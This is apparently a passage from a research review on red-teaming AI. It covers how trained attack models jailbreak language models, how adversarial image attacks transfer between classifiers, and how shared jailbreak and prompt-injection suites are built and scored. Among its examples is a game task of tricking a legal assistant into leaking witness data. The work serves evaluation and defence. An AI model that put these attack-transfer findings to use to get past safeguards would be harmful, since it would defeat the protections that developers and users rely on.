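Training an attack model and its target together is an extreme version of the hardest-target recipe, because the target keeps learning to resist the attacks it faces. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared two such methods in *DACE*. MAGIC, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, rewards the attack model mainly for success. DACE adds a reward for variety. It sorts attacks into a grid of 120 cells, covering 12 types of harm in 10 styles, and gives extra reward for attacks in cells the attack model has rarely used.

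The researchers tried each attack model on 600 harmful requests against three open models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the defenders from training:

| Attack model | Average on four other models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own training partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 24.7% | – |
| MAGIC, halfway | 43.9% | 29.5% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, end of training | 14.3% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| DACE, halfway | 63.5% | 59.8% | 4.5% |
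| DACE, end of training | 67.7% | 65.0% | 5.3% |

By the end of training, both training partners were very hard targets, and the untrained attack model beat each of them only about 10% of the time. Yet against other models, one trained attack model succeeded twice as often as the untrained one, while the other succeeded less than half as often. Training against a hard target evidently does not guarantee attacks that transfer.

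DACE's own row also shows that an attack model's success against the target it trained on can differ greatly from its success elsewhere. DACE's attack model was the strongest in the study, but it did worse against its training partner than the untrained model did (5.3% compared with 10.3%), because the partner had practised against exactly those attacks.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to variety. Near the end of training, DACE's attacks fell into 88% of the cells and MAGIC's into 46%. These percentages describe the attacks written, not coverage of a target's weaknesses, and they exaggerate the difference in variety. By Shannon entropy, which accounts for how evenly attacks are spread, DACE's variety was equivalent to about 32 equally used cells and MAGIC's to about 29. DACE seems to have used most of its extra cells rarely.

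The variety reward may have helped for a simpler reason, by giving the attack model useful feedback even when all its attacks failed. DACE's groups had only four attempts each, and at a success rate of around 5%, about four groups in five would contain no success. MAGIC's attack model gets little useful feedback from such a group. DACE still gives failed attacks half the variety reward, so their rewards can differ and keep the attack model exploring. The two methods also differ in other ways, including how the defender practises against old attacks. When the researchers removed only the variety reward, the attacks filled 35% of the grid by the end of training instead of all of it. However, that test measured the defender's safety, not how well the attacks worked on other models.

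Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they didn't reward variety. Their attack models settled on a few closely related approaches. Encouraging more varied wording made the attacks somewhat more diverse but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. They suspect that the rewards have to favour different strategies, because rewording the same one is too easy. A trained attack model can therefore reach a high success rate by exploiting only a handful of weaknesses, which makes its attacks a poor basis for a test suite meant to find many.

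### What small open models can show about frontier systems

These experiments are feasible with small models, but not with teams of human experts and a frontier model. Training one TRACE attack model against Qwen took about four hours on four GPUs. Researchers could train ten attack models on each of several targets, using identical rewards, to find out whether the 8-point and 16-point advantages are real.

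Skills learned on small models also work on much larger ones, at least within limits. After training on Qwen2.5 7B, TRACE's attack model succeeded 71% of the time on the 14B version, 67% on the 32B and 64% on the 72B. Even the last figure is well above its results on gpt-oss and Llama, which are smaller but come from other developers. This advantage of training on a related model is consistent with the effect of similarity in the replay studies. With five tries per request, the jointly trained attack model broke GPT-4o on 97% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 93%.

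These commercial models are bigger than the training targets, but they aren't among the hardest to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest target in the 2026 arena, so success against it is little evidence that the same attack model would have any success against Opus 4.5. The arena also tested planted attacks, while these studies mostly tested harmful requests in a chat.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns the source, the model that an attack model trains against. Even the hardest fixed target in the TRACE comparison lost about one time in five to a 3-billion-parameter model with no attack training. The competitions' method would have testers start with a model as hard to break as Opus 4.5. Experiments on small models can show that training against a single target produces narrow strategies and that using several targets helps, but they can't yet show whether an attack model would learn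 better strategies from a source that almost never fails, or learn nothing at all.

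## Experiments with image classifiers

In the experiments with language models, hard and easy sources also differed in developer, size or training data, so nobody could tell how much of the result was due to hardness alone. Image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "ostrich" or "school bus", allow a cleaner test. Researchers can make a classifier more robust by changing only one number in its training. They can also compute thousands of attacks on each version automatically, so the results don't depend on the habits of a few skilled people.

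### Image attacks and adversarial training

An attack on an image classifier is a small change to the pixels that makes the model choose the wrong class, although a person would see the same picture. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The attack budget, *ε*, is the most that the attacker may change any one of these values. With a budget of 8, often written as 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model chooses any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it choose a particular one, which is harder.

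An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how the model's error would change if each colour value in an image went up or down slightly. The set of these rates of change is called the gradient. The attacker moves every value a little in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. An attacker without a copy of the target does this on a source model, which image researchers also call a surrogate, and then tries the finished image on the target.

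The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters *θ* that give the lowest average loss *L*, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss under the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

min_*θ* E[ max_‖*δ*‖≤*ε* *L*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ].

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct class, *f*_*θ* is the model and E is the average over the training images. The max represents an attacker searching for the most damaging change within the budget, and the min adjusts the model to withstand it. In practice, the training program takes a few attack steps on each batch of images, then trains the model on the altered versions.

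The *ε* in this formula is the training budget, which is separate from the budget of any later attack. A training budget of zero gives an ordinary model, and larger budgets give more robust ones. Researchers can therefore train a series of models with the same design and images but different training budgets, and find out which is the best source of attacks. No developer of language models has published anything comparable.

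### Slightly robust sources

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, ran this experiment with ten versions of the ResNet50 classifier. They took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and assigned each a wrong class at random. They computed a targeted attack on each source classifier with an attack budget of 16 and tested the altered images on other classifiers.

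Their training budgets ran from 0 to 5, but on a different scale from the attack budget. They limited the total change to an image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colours scaled from 0 to 1) instead of the change to each value. These are the success rates for three of the sources:

| Training budget of the source | Eight convolutional networks (average) | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
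| 0 (ordinary training) | 43% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 33% | 11% |
| 1 | 57% | 36% | 27% |

Convolutional networks, including the source, scan an image with small filters. ViT and CLIP use transformers, the design behind most language models. Against the convolutional networks, attack success peaked when the source's training budget was about 0.1, which makes it only very slightly robust, and kept falling as the budget rose above 1. Against the two transformers, attacks made with a source trained at a budget of 1 worked better than those made with a source trained at 0.1.

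The best level of robustness for a source also depends on how the attacker measures progress, even on one set of targets. The table shows results for the most effective of the three measures the researchers tried. With cross-entropy, a more common measure, the average on the same eight networks was 54% for a training budget of 0.1 and 61% for a budget of 1.

When the targets had also had adversarial training (with a budget of 3), attacks from the ordinary source hardly worked, and success rose substantially as the source became more robust. So a very robust source was poor for attacking ordinary models but good for attacking robust ones.

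The idea for the experiment came from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). It distinguishes robust features, patterns that a small change can't hide, from non-robust features, which are easy to disturb. A cat's overall shape might be a robust feature and its whiskers a non-robust one. Ordinary classifiers use both kinds. The researchers found evidence that many non-robust features are small parts of larger, robust patterns, and concluded that attacks on robust models should transfer better.

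The later experiment showed that this holds only up to a point. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the small details that ordinary models rely on, so an attack computed on it does not change those details. To test this, they altered images until the source represented them almost exactly as it represented an unrelated picture, then checked whether other models did the same. On the network VGG16, the similarity between the two representations (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.33 with the ordinary source, 0.53 with a source trained at a budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again with one trained at a budget of 5.

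If a model has learned to ignore a detail, changing that detail does not help an attack computed on that model, even if a weaker model depends heavily on it. Attacks computed on the most robust model therefore miss the weaknesses that set weaker models apart, which is a problem for the coverage reading. In the 2026 arena, the 24 scenarios in which nobody broke Opus left a similar gap.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

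Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the peak as a trade-off between two properties of the source. One is how well its gradient agrees with the target's:

gradient similarity = (*g*_source · *g*_target) / (‖*g*_source‖ ‖*g*_target‖).

Each *g* is one model's gradient for the same image. A value of 1 means the same small change is the most damaging one for both models, while 0 means the gradients point in unrelated directions.

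The other property is smoothness, which is how steady the source's gradient stays as the image changes. An attack takes many small steps. If the gradient keeps changing direction along the way, the attack ends up exploiting peculiarities of that one model. (The researchers measured this with the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second derivatives, where a smaller value means a smoother model.)

Adversarial training makes a model smoother but reduces its gradient similarity to ordinary models. At small training budgets, smoothness improves quickly and similarity falls only a little, so attacks made on the model transfer better. As the budget grows, smoothness levels off while similarity keeps falling, and the attacks transfer worse. The most robust model is therefore not the best source of transferable attacks.

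The evidence for this account is good, though mostly correlational. Zhang and colleagues trained sources in many different ways and found that the two properties together explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the target and the attack budget. They also made sources smoother without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, untargeted attacks with a budget of 8 succeeded on one target 80% of the time from an ordinary source, 88% from an adversarially trained one, and 98% from one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours parameters whose close neighbours also work well. Adversarial training is therefore just one way to get the smoothness that makes a good source.

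The reason adversarial training reduces similarity is less certain, but the researchers suspect that the altered training images shift the model away from what it would learn from normal ones. Other changes to the training images had the same effect. When they trained sources mostly on blends of two pictures, gradient similarity fell, and success on the same target dropped from 80% to 31%.

How much smoothness and gradient similarity each matter also depends on the attack budget. A larger budget lets the attack move further from the original image, so it matters more that the gradient stays steady along the way. On the same target, the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4 to 0.75 at 16, while the correlation between gradient similarity and success fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

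### A comparison of 181 models

Springer and colleagues used source models of one design, and Zhang and colleagues used only a few designs. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) covered a much wider range, with 181 models and nine untargeted attack methods. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand such attacks. The researchers ranked the defended models by accuracy under direct attack and used the weakest, median and strongest as sources. The attack budget was 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

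The table shows how often the targets chose the wrong class, averaged over all nine methods:

| Targets | No attack | Undefended sources | Weakest defended source | Median defended source | Strongest defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6% | 77% | 21% | 27% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12% | 15% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24% | 57% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
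| ImageNet, defended | 28% | 30% | 32% | 33% | 33% |

A tester who always attacked the hardest target would use the source in the last column. Attacks from that source would raise the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 models by 22 percentage points, compared with 71 points for attacks from undefended sources.

Yet these results show the same asymmetry as the competitions. Attacks from the strongest defended source raised the error rates of undefended models, which are easy to fool, by 22 points, while attacks from undefended sources raised those of defended models by only 2.5 points.

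Attacks built on defended source models worked better against defended targets than those built on undefended ones, although the averages are low because they include several weak methods. VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest methods, increased errors on defended CIFAR-10 models by 3.4 points with undefended sources and by 17.2 points with the median defended source. Fenaux and colleagues point out that earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended sources and so greatly underestimated the danger to defended models.

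Among the defended sources, robustness made little difference to how well attacks worked. The researchers chose ten more CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the ranking, and used them to attack all the other defended models. Across the nine attack methods, the correlation between a source's robustness and its attacks' success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers conclude that robustness isn't a significant factor, but ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate effect. An observed correlation of 0.5 among ten models is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to nearly 0.9. Still, if the most robust source were reliably the best, the results for nine methods should show some sign of it.

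One method, LGV, was an exception on undefended targets. From the strongest defended source, it made undefended CIFAR-10 models fail on 95% of images, compared with 98% from undefended sources. LGV first trains the source further, in large steps and without any defence, which Fenaux and colleagues think may remove the source's robustness. If so, the attack is no longer really an attack on a hard model. Excluding LGV lowers the strongest defended source's average on undefended CIFAR-10 models from 28% to 20%.

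### A study with the opposite result

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a different conclusion about undefended targets. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet classifier designs, so each design had an ordinary and a robust version. They then tested transfer from four small designs to eight larger ones, in both versions, using untargeted attacks computed on 2,000 images with a method called MIG and an attack budget of 16.

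The table gives their results as error rates, for comparison with the previous study:

| Targets | No attack | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 67% | 73% |
| Adversarially trained | 36% | 52% | 87% |

The two studies agree that robust sources are better against adversarially trained targets. Here, robust sources cut accuracy to 13%, compared with 48% for ordinary ones. The studies disagree about ordinary targets. Fenaux and colleagues found robust sources far worse, but here they were slightly better, cutting accuracy to 27% instead of 33%.

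The 6-point advantage was small but consistent. The robust version of a source did better than its ordinary version in 27 of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Three of the five exceptions were pairs from the same family, such as a small and a large EfficientNet. In a fourth, the source was an EfficientNet and the target was a MobileNet whose design borrows from EfficientNet. Ordinary sources therefore seem to work best on close relatives, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer between similar language models.

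Awad and colleagues believe that robust models rely on features that have a recognisable meaning and that many other models share. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust version of one network relied mostly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. Dziemian and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the competition results, that attacks on well-defended models exploit something more basic. But Awad and colleagues support their explanation with only a few example images, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the transfer rates.

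### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies differ in several ways at once, and neither tested which difference matters. The size of the attack budget is the best candidate, since it was 4 or 8 in one study and 16 in the other. Zhang and colleagues happened to test this on three commercial image-recognition services. They used the same sources each time and changed only the attack budget. These are the success rates of their untargeted attacks:

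| Source | Amazon, budget 8 | Amazon, budget 16 | Baidu, budget 8 | Baidu, budget 16 | Alibaba, budget 8 | Alibaba, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| Training budget of 1 | 9.6% | 24.0% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Training budget of 5 | 7.8% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 60.0% |

At an attack budget of 8, the most robust source did worse than the ordinary one on all three services. At 16, it did better on two and about equally well on the third. This reversal fits the finding that smoothness matters more at larger budgets. If the same reversal occurs in the models that the two studies used, both studies would be right, but nobody has varied the budget on those models.

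The strength of adversarial training may also matter. Awad and colleagues used a training budget of 2 for each colour value. RobustBench tests its models with budgets of 4 on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, and developers presumably trained their models to withstand attacks of about that size. The robust sources in *Defense That Attacks* may therefore be closer to the peak.

They are probably not at the peak, though. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing every one by 2/255 gives a total change of 2/255 × √150,528, or about 3, on the scale that Springer and colleagues used, where the peak for most ImageNet models was at 0.1. The conversion is rough because the two kinds of budget allow different kinds of change, but it suggests that weak adversarial training alone can't explain the disagreement.

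The same calculation helps explain why defended sources did so badly on CIFAR-10. Those images have only 3,072 colour values, so a training budget of 8 allows a total change of about 1.7. When Springer and colleagues repeated their test of representations on CIFAR-10, the source matched other models best when its training allowed a total change of 0.03 to 0.05. When training allowed a total change of 1, the match was worse than with an ordinary source for all ten targets. If the RobustBench models had training budgets of about 8, even the weaker ones were probably trained with far more than the best amount of change.

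The attack method is another possible cause. Awad and colleagues measured transfer mainly with MIG, an attack designed to work across different kinds of network, which Fenaux and colleagues didn't include. The ranking of sources can depend on the method. With SSAH, the weakest of the nine attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models, defended sources produced error rates of 11–16%, compared with 9% for undefended sources. The comparison may also favour undefended sources, because researchers have usually developed and tested these methods on undefended models, and Fenaux and colleagues used the undefended sources that the inventors recommended where they could. It is unclear how much this matters.

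Accuracy on unaltered images is the least likely explanation for the disagreement between the two studies. In *Defense That Attacks*, the adversarially trained targets were about 14 points less accurate than the ordinary ones, while the gap between defended and undefended models on ImageNet in the other study was only 4 points. But according to Zhang and colleagues, models that often misclassify normal images should produce worse attacks, and the less accurate models in *Defense That Attacks* produced better ones. The ordinary targets were similarly accurate in both studies, so their accuracy can't explain the disagreement either.

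Awad and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers could settle much of this by repeating the MIG attacks with budgets of 4 and 8.

### Counting every attack or only the successful ones

Fenaux et al. and Awad et al. tried every image they computed on the target models, including any that had failed to fool the source model. Including failed attacks puts hard source models at a disadvantage, because more attacks on them fail. The transfer matrix from the 2026 arena covers only attacks that had already succeeded on their source model.

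Let S mean that an image fools the source and T that it fools the target. The rate in the image studies is

P(T) = P(S) × P(T|S) + P(not S) × P(T|not S),

while the competition's transfer rate is P(T|S) alone. Suppose researchers compute 100 images on each of two invented sources. All 100 fool the ordinary source, and 77 of them also fool the target. Only 30 fool the robust source. Of those, 24 also fool the target, as do four of the 70 that failed on the source. If every image counts, the ordinary source wins by 77% to 28%, the same averages that Fenaux and colleagues found for undefended and strongly defended sources. If only successful attacks count, the robust source wins by 80% to 77%.

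The published averages include both images that fooled the source and images that didn't, so the transfer rate for successful attacks alone may be quite different. Fenaux and colleagues could calculate that rate from their own results. If the strongest defended source resisted most of the attacks, those that did fool it may have transferred very well.

Failed attacks probably matter much less in *Defense That Attacks*. With an attack budget of 5, MIG had already reduced the accuracy of the four robust sources to between 9% and 17%. At a budget of 16, nearly every image must have fooled its source, so counting only successful attacks would change little. This is another way the attack budget could explain the disagreement, since a large budget lets attacks succeed even on a robust source and so removes most of that source's disadvantage.

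Counting only successful attacks works for the transfer reading, but a test of the economy reading has to count failed attempts too, because they also take effort. A failed attempt takes a little computing time in image research but can take a human expert hours. The competition's matrix leaves out the 99.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5 that failed, some of which may well have worked on weaker models.

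Image results may not carry over to language models for other reasons too. An attack on a language model has no fixed budget, since the attacker can rewrite the whole message or start a different conversation. Developers also don't set a model's safety with a single number, so nobody knows whether a very well-defended language model is past a peak like the one Springer and colleagues found. The competition matrix shows no sign of such a peak, since attacks from Opus transferred well to every other model. But the matrix includes only successful attacks, so it can't show whether hard language models are poor sources mainly because most attacks on them fail.

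## How shared attack suites are built

People who build an attack suite usually start with far more successful attacks than they want to run on every new model. The 2025 competition alone produced more than 60,000, many of them near-copies. They keep a small selection, and their rule for choosing it can change which model looks safest.

### Quotas for each model and scenario

Gray Swan used much the same rule after both of its competitions. For the 2025 suite, called ART (Agent Red Teaming), a stricter automated judge first rechecked the successful attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the organisers then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of source model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840, so almost every combination must have supplied all five.

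In 2026 the limit was nine attacks per combination, but the resulting suite was much less even across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 attacks out of a possible 369, while Claude Opus 4.5 supplied only 44 because participants had broken it in few scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues warn that attacks from less robust models dominate the suite.

This makes strong models look safer. The table shows how the attack success rate on Opus would change if the organisers had built the suite differently from the same 2,679 attacks:

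| Composition of the suite | Attack success rate on Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attacks, as sampled | 2.5% |
| Equal weight for each of the 13 source models | about 5% or more |
| Only the 44 attacks from Opus | at least 50% |

The middle figure is a lower bound based on the published ranges. Attacks from Opus worked on it again at least 50% of the time, those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 12%, and those from GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 at least 1% each. Even if attacks from the other eight models never worked, the average over 13 sources would still be 5%. A score on an attack suite therefore means little unless the reader knows where the attacks came from.

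### Highest average success

Another rule is to try every attack on a panel of models and keep those that work best on average. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used this rule to build the b3 benchmark, which tests the language models inside AI agents. They turned ten simulated applications into a game. In one, players had to trick a legal assistant into emailing an outsider protected information about a witness.

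The game assigned each of its 947 players at random to one of seven models and kept them there. This largely stopped players from developing an attack on an easy model and then moving it to a hard one, as participants in Gray Swan's competitions could. Players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers reran each successful attack on all seven models and averaged its scores. They kept the best seven attacks for each application at each of three levels of defence, 210 in total.

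Choosing attacks this way produces a powerful suite, but not necessarily a varied one. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, compared several selection rules. They used four automated methods to attack four small open models with 200 harmful requests, selected some of the resulting prompts, and tried them on ten other models:

| Selection rule | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Requests that broke a typical model |
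|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.1% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| Highest success on the four small models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Best prompt for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| One prompt per request, then highest success | 80.3% | 75.6% | 81.0% |

Two models counted as distinguishable if the 95% confidence intervals for their attack success rates didn't overlap. The last column shows the share of the 200 requests for which at least one prompt worked on a model, averaged over the ten models.

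Picking the most successful prompts raised the success rate by 29 percentage points compared with random choice. But it hardly changed the number of different requests that broke a typical model, and the suite distinguished seven fewer of the 45 pairs of models. Taking the requests in turn raised the success rate by less but did much better on both other measures. It is probably the best of these rules for a general-purpose suite.

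A builder could also choose different attacks for each target. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared prompt-injection templates that earlier testers had used repeatedly on five models. It chose templates using half of the runs and measured success on the other half. A fixed template succeeded 70.3% of the time, one template chosen for all five models 70.2%, and a template chosen separately for each model 80.6%.

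The fixed template was already the most successful overall, so a different single template for the whole panel could hardly have done better. Most of the gain from choosing a template for each model came from GPT-5.4 mini, on which success rose from 54% to 96%. The templates had also run under different settings. When Bhatti and Vaddina matched the runs more closely, one comparison put the average gain at only 1.3 points (95% interval −3.6 to 8.2). Choosing attacks for each model may find more failures, but this study can't establish how many more. Doing so would also make comparisons less fair, because each model would face a different test.

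### Attacks of every known type

The industry consortium MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate family of safety benchmarks, starts from types of attack instead of source models. It released version 1.0 of its jailbreak test in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sorted known single-message jailbreaks into eight categories by how they work. They chose 12 jailbreaks, with at least one from each category, but left one out of the results because their automated judge couldn't assess it properly.

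Most jailbreak methods have adjustable settings. The researchers tried different settings on three models and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They then applied each method to 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm.

They chose the requests by a similar process, sending about 12,000 candidates to 12 models and keeping those that at least two answered unsafely. Of these, they favoured requests that most of the models answered safely. A request that every model already answers unsafely is useless for testing a jailbreak, since the jailbreak can't make the result any worse.

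Such a suite can't miss a category of known attacks just because none of them has worked against the hardest target. But one or two examples may represent a category poorly, and a list of published methods doesn't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Greedy coverage

None of these suites is built by choosing attacks for what they add to those already selected. In greedy coverage, the builder does this by adding, at each step, the attack that breaks the most model–scenario pairs not yet broken by the suite.

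Suppose testers have six attacks that they can use in any of three scenarios. They try each attack on three invented models, of which A is the hardest target and C the weakest. The table shows the scenarios in which each attack worked:

| Attack | Source | Worked on A in | Worked on B in | Worked on C in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Scenario 1 | Scenarios 1 and 2 | Scenarios 1 and 2 |
| 2 | A | Scenario 1 | Scenario 1 | Scenarios 1 and 2 |
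| 3 | A | Scenario 2 | None | Scenario 2 |
| 4 | B | None | Scenarios 1 and 2 | Scenarios 1 and 2 |
| 5 | B | None | Scenario 3 | Scenario 3 |
| 6 | C | None | None | Scenarios 2 and 3 |

Together, the attacks break eight of the nine model–scenario pairs, all except A in scenario 3. Greedy coverage can fill a three-attack suite with attacks that break all eight. It starts with attack 1, which breaks five pairs, then adds attack 5 for B and C in scenario 3 and attack 3 for A in scenario 2. Attacks 2 and 4 each break four pairs, but they are left out because attack 1 already breaks all of those.

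The next table compares this suite with three others of the same size. Each model faces nine tries, because the testers use all three attacks in all three scenarios:

| Rule | Attacks chosen | Pairs broken | Successes on A | Successes on B | Successes on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest source only | 1, 2, 3 | 6 of 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Best attack from each source | 1, 4, 6 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
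| Highest average success | 1, 2, 4 | 5 of 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Greedy coverage | 1, 5, 3 | 8 of 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The suite chosen by greedy coverage exposes every known failure, but it separates the models less clearly than the suite with one attack from each source. The same three attacks may not be best for both a developer, who needs to see as many different failures as possible to fix a model, and a customer, who needs clear differences in scores to choose between models.

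The greedy method doesn't always find the best suite, because an attack chosen early can prove a poor choice once later ones are added. A standard mathematical result guarantees that the greedy suite breaks at least 1 − 1/*e* times as many pairs (about 63%) as the best suite of the same size. Checking every suite quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten attacks from 1,000.

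Greedy coverage tends to select an unreliable attack if it happens to break a pair that no other attack has broken. Testers should therefore run each attack several times before selection and count a pair as broken only if the attack works reasonably often. The method also depends on the builder's list of pairs. If two different flaws cause failures in the same scenario, the method counts them as one and may leave out the attack that reveals the second flaw.

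### Bias against the source model

In the invented example, the suite of attacks from A makes A look no safer than B because the testers chose attacks that had already beaten A. In the actual 2026 results, attacks that had beaten Opus worked on it again at least 50% of the time, but worked on one other model only 44% of the time. A suite made only of these attacks would have ranked Opus as less safe than that model, although Opus was the hardest target in the competition.

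Researchers encountered this problem before jailbreak suites existed. In *Beat the AI* (2020), Max Bartolo and colleagues asked people to write reading-comprehension questions that a particular model would get wrong. Questions written against stronger models were generally harder for other models too, much like the attacks in the competitions. In 2021, Jason Phang and colleagues studied test sets chosen to be difficult for one model. When they used a stronger model to choose the questions, scores fell in general, but that model's scores fell most, and the ranking of the other models could change depending on which model they used.

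The simplest remedy is to score each model without the attacks that were collected against it. Bazinska and colleagues tried this with b3, and the ranking stayed the same. The ranking was also similar when the suite had one attack collected against each source model for every application and level, and the strength of the attacks mattered more than their source.

These checks probably covered only about seven of the 34 models the researchers tested. The researchers report that the rank correlation in one comparison, 0.57, was higher than about 90% of random rankings would give. That is about right for seven models, but with 34 models the figure would be over 99.9%. The b3 results are therefore reassuring about suites that mix several sources, but they don't show that a suite from a single source would be fair.

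MLCommons goes further and refuses to test any model that helped to create or tune its attacks. It made one exception by mistake. A small Qwen model had helped to write the prompts for one of the 11 attacks, and the researchers noticed only after they had tested it. If *R* is the share of Qwen's answers under attack that were unsafe, leaving out that attack would lower *R* by at most

(1 − *R*) / 10.

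For example, if *R* were 40%, the largest possible drop would be 6 percentage points, which would happen if that one attack had always succeeded. Maple and colleagues calculate that this wouldn't change Qwen's grade. But the limit covers only one attack. The researchers also used Qwen to choose settings for the others, so some of those may suit Qwen unusually well too.

### When a suite can't separate models

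An attack that nearly always works, or nearly always fails, says little about which of two models is safer. In the Rasch model, the information that one try gives about a model's robustness is

*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds. This is highest at 50%. At 2% it is about 13 times lower, so a tester would need about 13 times as many tries to estimate the model's robustness equally well.

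A suite of attacks developed against weak models has trouble ranking strong ones. In the 2026 replays, attacks developed against Qwen3 VL 235B almost never beat Opus or Sonnet, so even hundreds of them could hardly separate the two. A suite developed against hard targets has trouble ranking weak models if its attacks beat all of them almost every time. To rank models across the whole range, a suite needs attacks of different strengths, including some from the hardest targets.

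The number of queries can have the same effect as the choice of attacks. With one query per ART scenario, models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After ten queries, most models had failed in nearly all of them. ART can therefore separate many models much better by how quickly they fail than by whether they ever fail.

The MLCommons results show that an attack suite can work on smaller models but have little average effect on larger ones. Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7% across eight models. The average rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, including Qwen, so it must have been close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they recognised the jailbreaks or couldn't understand the altered requests. Older public attacks may be too weak to test such models.

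Leaving out a category of request can also change which model looks safest. Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They repeatedly used some of the requests to pick the safer of two models, then compared its results on the rest with those of whichever model was safer there. On average, the model they picked did 0.3 percentage points worse when they split the requests at random, but 4.5 points worse when the remaining requests came from categories they hadn't used to pick it.

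Copyright requests caused much of this difference. In a related calculation over every pair of models, removing these requests cut the gap between the two kinds of split from 4.1 points to 1.1. The shortfall was also below 0.8 points on six other collections of safety tests. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection framework, the shortfall rose from 0.3–0.4 points to 2.7–2.8 when the researchers held out whole groups of tasks. A builder can't count on well-chosen attacks to make up for missing tasks.

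### Ageing

Any fixed suite becomes easier as developers improve their models, which is why Anthropic switched to a newer injection benchmark. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the success rates originally reported for some jailbreaks. One reason they suggest is that newer models resist these attacks better.

A model can also do well on an old suite without becoming much safer. Dziemian and colleagues cite October 2025 work by Milad Nasr and colleagues showing that adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had blocked every attack in earlier tests.

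The obvious answer is to replace suites regularly. Gray Swan plans new competitions, and Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed their method so that builders can rerun it with newer models and attacks. But scores on a new suite can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. If a developer's latest model scores 3% on a new suite and its previous model scored 1% on the old one, the difference could come from the model or the suite. To find out which, testers have to run some older models on the new suite too.

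### What builders publish

A published suite becomes outdated faster, because developers can train their models to resist the exact attacks in it. Publishing also gives those attacks to anyone who wants to misuse them. Builders therefore hold back the attacks that would be most useful for testing strong models.

After the 2026 competition, Gray Swan published the software for running the scenarios but released only the 95 attacks that had failed on every closed model. The public can use these attacks to study weak open models but not to rank closed ones. The company offers to run the full suite for researchers who ask.

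Bazinska and colleagues also withheld their best attacks from the published collection. The attacks in that collection score 0.18 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the 210 in the benchmark. Outsiders who use the public version therefore run a much weaker test, and the researchers' checks suggest that weaker attacks can change the ranking.

MLCommons keeps even the names of its jailbreak methods secret, although authorised auditors can examine them. This secrecy limits which models MLCommons can test, because sending a prompt to a closed model also gives the prompt to the company that runs it. This is partly why version 1.0 covers only open-weight models, which MLCommons can run without losing control of the prompts.

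The 2026 organisers accepted some loss of secrecy to help developers improve their defences. They gave each partner company all the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models. Anthropic, one of the partners, therefore received 1,294 of the 2,679 attacks in the suite, or 48%. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained a model on them, but the suite is no longer a fully independent test of later Claude models. A fairer test would use only attacks that the developer never received, or report the results for those attacks separately.

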